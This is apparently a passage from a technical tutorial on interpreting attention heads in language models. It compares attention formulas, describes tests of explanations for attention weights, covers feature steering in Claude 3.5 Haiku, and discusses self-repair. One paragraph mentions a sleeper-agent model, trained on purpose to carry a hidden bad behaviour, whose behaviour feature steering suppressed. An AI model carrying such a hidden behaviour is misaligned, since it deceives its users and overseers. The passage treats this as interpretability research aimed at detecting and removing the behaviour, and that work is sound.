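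OpenMOSS, the group at Fudan University that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders for the MLPs to build a complete replacement model, in which both the attention and MLP layers consist of interpretable units. The circuit tracer for Qwen3-1.7B that Lin and colleagues described uses such a model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, attention units appear as nodes in the tracer's graphs, so a user can select one and see a list of the features that directed its attention. Because Lorsa uses softmax, this list can still omit a term like T3.

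### Attention weights without a fixed sum

Several architectures relax the rule that attention weights sum to 1, but most keep the shared denominator. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, compare some of them. Off-by-one attention adds 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to adding a position with a fixed score of 0 and no value. The learned bias in gpt-oss is a generalisation of this. Bae and colleagues' own method rescales the weights after the softmax:

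$$w_k = \alpha\,a_k + \frac{\bar\alpha - \alpha}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ depends on the query token, $\bar\alpha$ is a running average of $\alpha$ from training, and $n$ is the number of keys. The table shows the results of these formulas for the row of four, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\bar\alpha = 0.8$. It also includes the ReLU attention that Ran-Milo studied, which divides each positive score by $n$.

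| Attention formula | A's weight | Without T1 | Without T2 | Without T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.399 | 0.475 |
| Off-by-one | 0.624 | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.464 |
| Affine-scaled | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.275 | 0.313 |
| ReLU | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

T3 affects A's weight under every formula except ReLU. In off-by-one attention T1 matters too, as it does with the learned bias in gpt-oss.

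Affine scaling multiplies every derivative of a weight by $\alpha$, so all the effects shrink by the same factor and the competing scores together still have as much influence as A's own score. The added constant also makes positions harder to compare. The ratio of A's weight to C's falls from 20.1 to 4.4, and it now depends on $\alpha$ and the rest of the row as well as the difference between the two scores. An analyst would also have to explain why the query token produced that value of $\alpha$.

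Bae and colleagues designed their method to improve training and performance, not to simplify explanations. As motivation, they report that the average dot product between queries and keys falls steadily during training, and suggest that models may be learning to weaken the competition between tokens. In a standard softmax model, however, a fall in the average has no effect on competition if all the scores in a row fall by the same amount, so the differences between scores would be better evidence.

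With ReLU attention, A's weight of 0.750 is its score of 3 divided by 4, so the list of terms for that score is enough to explain the weight. T1 contributes 0.5, T2 contributes 0.25 and T3 contributes nothing, which matches the order of the list. The split is exact as long as the score is positive. Once the score reaches zero, further negative terms don't change the weight, so if either of two terms is enough to bring the weight to zero, removing only one of them has no effect.

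These formulas are part of how a model computes attention, so an explanation that uses them describes the model itself rather than a substitute. But applying one to an existing softmax model would change what its heads copy. The model would then need retraining, which would produce a different model, as sparse post-training does.

Some competition between tokens would remain even in a ReLU model. The head adds its output to the residual stream, and the normalisation step before the next component divides the whole vector by a measure of its size. If the head copies more from B, the vector may grow, and the part that came from A is then smaller when it reaches the next component. The weight on A would have a simple explanation, but its effect on later layers would still depend on what the head copied from other tokens.

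## Testing an explanation of where a head attends

An explanation of an attention weight lists a few terms and implies that the others hardly matter. An analyst can check this for any explanation, regardless of the method used to find it, by changing the scores in the row and recomputing the softmax. Suppose a single-score decomposition gives "T1 and T2" as the explanation for A's weight of 0.644 in the row of four.

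### Removing terms and keeping them

The test begins by removing the named terms from every position in the row. Without T1 and T2, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −2, and A's weight is 0.399. This is above an equal share of 0.25, so the explanation fails: something it left out still raises A's weight. Removing T2 and T3 instead lowers A's weight to exactly 0.25.

The analyst has to subtract T1 and T2 from every score in the row. If the analyst subtracted them from A's score alone, A's weight would fall to 0.083 and the incomplete explanation would seem to pass the test. Removing the same number of random terms gives a useful comparison. Franco and colleagues used random signals as a control both when they removed signals from the residual stream and when they boosted them.

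The next step is to keep only the named terms and compare the rebuilt row with the real one. With only T1 and T2, the weights are 0.175, 0.475, 0.175 and 0.175. A gets too little attention, while B and C get far too much. The KL divergence from the real row is 0.152. A row of equal weights has a divergence of 0.439, so the named terms remove about two thirds of that divergence. Yan and colleagues compared patterns this way even though the error in their rebuilt queries, keys and values stayed below 4% in every layer of GPT-2 Small.

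An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the earlier example where T2 consists of two terms of 4, an explanation might name only one of them. Keeping only that term gives A a weight of 0.948, close to the real 0.9995. Removing it leaves A at 0.973, which shows that the explanation is missing a term. In the original row, T2 alone meets ACC++'s removal criterion at $k = 2.5$, but keeping only T2 gives A a weight of 0.475 instead of 0.644.

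### Changing a rival

An explanation that covers the competition between positions should predict how A's weight changes when another position changes. Suppose the key-side feature behind T3 disappears from C, so that C's score rises from 0 to 2. Someone who knows about T3 can predict that A's weight will fall to 0.534. The explanation "T1 and T2" leaves out C, so it predicts no change.

A's weight should still be 7.4 times B's after this edit. If the ratio changes, the edit also affected the query or another key, as edits to the text often do. Editing C's key inside the head avoids changing the query or the other keys. Friedman and colleagues ran a text-level version of the test by adding copies of a distractor word. Adding neutral words in the same place would be a good control.

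Swapping terms between two positions tests both positions at once. If we swap T2 and T3 between A and C, the two positions exchange weights exactly. If we swap only T2, A keeps a weight of 0.366 and C gets only 0.134, so T2 doesn't account for the whole difference between them.

Lee and colleagues used this kind of swap on keys in small trained heads. Swapping the parts of the keys that carried both hidden variables moved all the attention from one position to the other, which the category swap in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct did not do.

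Another informative test is to delete the token a head favours and record where the head attends instead. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by scoring A's kind of token higher than B's. Luger and colleagues would like to know how often heads do this, and the deletion test would help to find out.

### Adding a constant

Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it should leave the explanation unchanged too. In a real head, the analyst can do this by adding one fixed vector to every key after any rotary rotation. Every score in the row then changes by the same amount, the dot product of the query with that vector.

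A single-score list fails this test. If the constant is 5, the list for A gains a top entry of 5 that has no effect on the attention. Integrated-gradient credits for whole positions also fail, but score differences, relative attention and integrated-gradient credits for terms pass. The result doesn't depend on the prompt, so each method needs this test only once. In gpt-oss, the analyst must also add the constant to the learned bias in the softmax denominator, or the attention weights will change.

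### Other prompts and other lengths

An explanation can pass every test on one row and still suggest the wrong general rule, as with the HeadVis head that handled years only up to 1986. That head also has two unrelated attention patterns, one from the end of a long word to its beginning (from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability") and one from a line break to an earlier line break. An explanation based on years would fail on these examples even if it were right about years, so the analyst has to say which texts the explanation covers.

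Carefully written prompts can make an explanation look more general than it is. Luger and colleagues found that a head attends from a country to the one foreign city in a list. A country's query vector had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were positively related, so the head's weights reverse the sign. These measurements are good evidence for the mechanism, but when the researchers returned to ordinary text, some of the passages with strong attention weren't about places, and in others all the places came from the same region.

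They suggest that a grader model could check an explanation against every example in a dataset if someone can write the explanation down precisely enough. They couldn't yet do so for the head that selects multiple-choice answers.

Changing the length of the text tests whether the explanation accounts for the number of competing positions. With 100 more positions like C, A's weight is 0.153, which is about 16 times an equal share, compared with 2.6 times in the original row. Raw weights from texts of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, which is why ACC++ divides its threshold by the length of the row.

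### Steering features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

All these tests concern the head's own weights. Kamath and colleagues also tested whether the features they identified affect the model's answers. They steered the features, which means scaling a feature's activation up or down, or adding the feature where it was absent.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, they chose the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt" and scaled down the "Name of Aunt/Uncle" features on "Sally", but only as an input to those heads' QK circuits. This didn't change what the heads could copy, so the edit acted by changing where the heads attended. Haiku stopped completing the prompt with "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

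Within a single head, this edit changes only the score of "Sally", so a list of that score's terms is enough to predict the direction of the change. The result shows that the feature matters for attention to "Sally" and for the answer, but it would have been the same if terms missing from the list had also kept attention away from the other tokens.

For the French prompt about the opposite of "petit", suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku much less likely to answer "grand". It started to predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are close in meaning to "petit". Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. As in the Ivory Coast example, the query-side result doesn't show which scores were responsible.

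In the multiple-choice question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" features on the key side in three ways:

- They suppressed the features on the tokens of answer B, the correct one.
- They suppressed them on B and added them to A.
- They suppressed them on B and added them to C.

The edited tokens ran from the content of one answer to the start of the next answer's content. Kamath and colleagues report that these experiments validated the mechanism. The last two experiments come closest to changing a rival, since they raise the scores of competing answers, but they also lower B's scores, so they don't separate the two effects.

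In the most detailed experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They added one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature on the query side of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less from "yellow" to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Even moderate steering changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The measurements cover both the attention weights and the answer, so they support the whole chain from features to attention to output.

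Scaling the output of just one concordance or discordance head also reversed the answer, and using several heads strengthened the effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head may be enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 just because the answer is far too large.

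Later work also supports the claim that feature-level attention terms affect behaviour. Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues, in *Feature-Resolved Attention*, split attention into contributions from features and used these contributions to steer two models deliberately trained to misbehave. One was a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden bad behaviour, and steering suppressed that behaviour completely.

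These experiments are strong evidence that the named features influence attention and output, but much weaker evidence that an explanation accounts for all the competition in a row. To test that, an analyst would have to use the full row of scores to predict how much each weight changes, then compare the predictions with the measured changes.

### Self-repair

In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts attending to it and compensates. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. This fits their suspicion, but they left closer study to future work.

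The general phenomenon is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach a model to cope with damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect on the output. For many heads in the later layers, later components made up for only part of the head's lost effect.

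On the IOI task, disabling GPT-2 Small's three name mover heads does much less damage than expected. The gap between the output scores of the right and wrong names changes by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, attribute this to eight known backup heads. Disabling the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

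Some of this compensation comes from changes in attention. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studies heads that lower the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so these heads suppress it less. Two of them account for 39% of the self-repair on this task. Disabling the name movers also changes how much the later heads attend to the names, because that attention depends on what the name movers write.

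Self-repair doesn't affect tests on a single row, because a head's weights depend only on its inputs and a later head can't restore a weight that the analyst has lowered. It does affect tests that measure the model's answer. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't refute an explanation of the weight, as with attention self-repair inside one head. Freezing the other heads' patterns, as Kamath and colleagues did, prevents those heads from compensating by attending elsewhere. The result shows what the edited heads contribute without that compensation, not what the intact model would do after the same edit.

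Gong and colleagues offer a way to find the heads that compensate. They measure how much disabling a head $u$ changes the output, first in the intact model and then with a chosen set of heads $S$ already disabled:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z$ is the vector of output scores with the listed heads disabled, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in it. Disabling a backup has a small effect while $S$ is intact and a large one once $S$ is disabled. With the name movers as $S$, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Disabling other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are disabled, not just on how much damage this causes.

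Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on at all. In their view, these parts already oppose the disabled component in the intact model, and disabling it only removes what they were opposing. They varied a component's signal in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and fitted a line to the contribution of each later part $r$:

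$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the part counteracts the signal. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 later parts had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. A part that switched on at a threshold would have produced a bend instead of a line.

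Most of this evidence concerns MLP neurons, though seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit followed the same rule. The evidence conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of backups as dormant. It is therefore better to test attention by steering a feature at several strengths, since a single deletion can't distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one.

### Whether a weight matters

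Explaining why a weight is high doesn't show that the weight affects the output, which also depends on the values. Most attention sinks have large weights but contribute almost nothing to the output. C's weight is only 0.032 and A's is 0.644, but C would contribute about as much as A if its value were 20 times as large in the direction that affects the answer.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, studies a small transformer that classifies elliptic curves from a sequence of 128 numbers. One first-layer head gave position 11 an average weight of 0.101, more than any other position listed. But replacing the model's vector at that position with one from a curve of the other class closed less than 1% of the gap between the outputs for the two curves. Replacing the vector at position 31 had the largest effect, 3.4%, though the head gave that position a weight below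 0.01. The replaced vector can affect the output through every head, so this isn't a clean test of one head, but it does show that a high weight is poor evidence of importance.

The features that explain an attention weight may also differ from those that explain the head's output. Friedman and colleagues describe a possible feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. The head would attend to that token because of its position, and what it copied would depend on the token's meaning. Finding that the adjective matters to the output would therefore not explain why the head attended there.

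An analyst should therefore measure errors in the weights and in the output separately. *DimPO* (2026), which presents a method for shortening queries and keys, reports both the KL divergence between the original and new attention weights and the squared error in the weighted sum of values. The two errors can differ considerably. If A and B carry the same content and the other two positions carry nothing, the real row copies 0.731 units of that content and the row rebuilt from T1 and T2 copies 0.650. The error in the output is 0.081, about half the error in A's weight.

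We can test whether a head's pattern matters by replacing its weights with equal weights on every token it may attend to. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses this method to test whether a model's recovery from corrupted inputs depends on particular heads. With equal weights, the head still copies an average of the values, so a change in the answer shows that the choice of tokens mattered. Setting the head's output to zero would test the choice and the copied content together. If the answer doesn't change, the analyst should repeat the test with the other heads' patterns frozen before concluding that the pattern is unimportant.

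### Choosing a method

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which features raise or lower this one score? | Single-score decomposition |
| Why does A get more attention than C? | Split the difference between their scores into feature pairs |
| Why is A's weight this high? | Integrated gradients over the whole row, then remove the top terms and recompute the softmax |
| Which competing positions matter? | Remove a term from the row and calculate each position's entry in the sum |
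| Why did A's weight change between two prompts? | Compare A's score and $L$, the combined strength of its competitors, in both |
| What does the head do in general? | Train sparse features to rebuild its whole pattern, then test the rule on varied texts |
| Does the pattern affect the answer? | Replace the weights with equal shares, with and without freezing other heads |
| Are other heads compensating? | Look for heads whose removal matters more after the edit |
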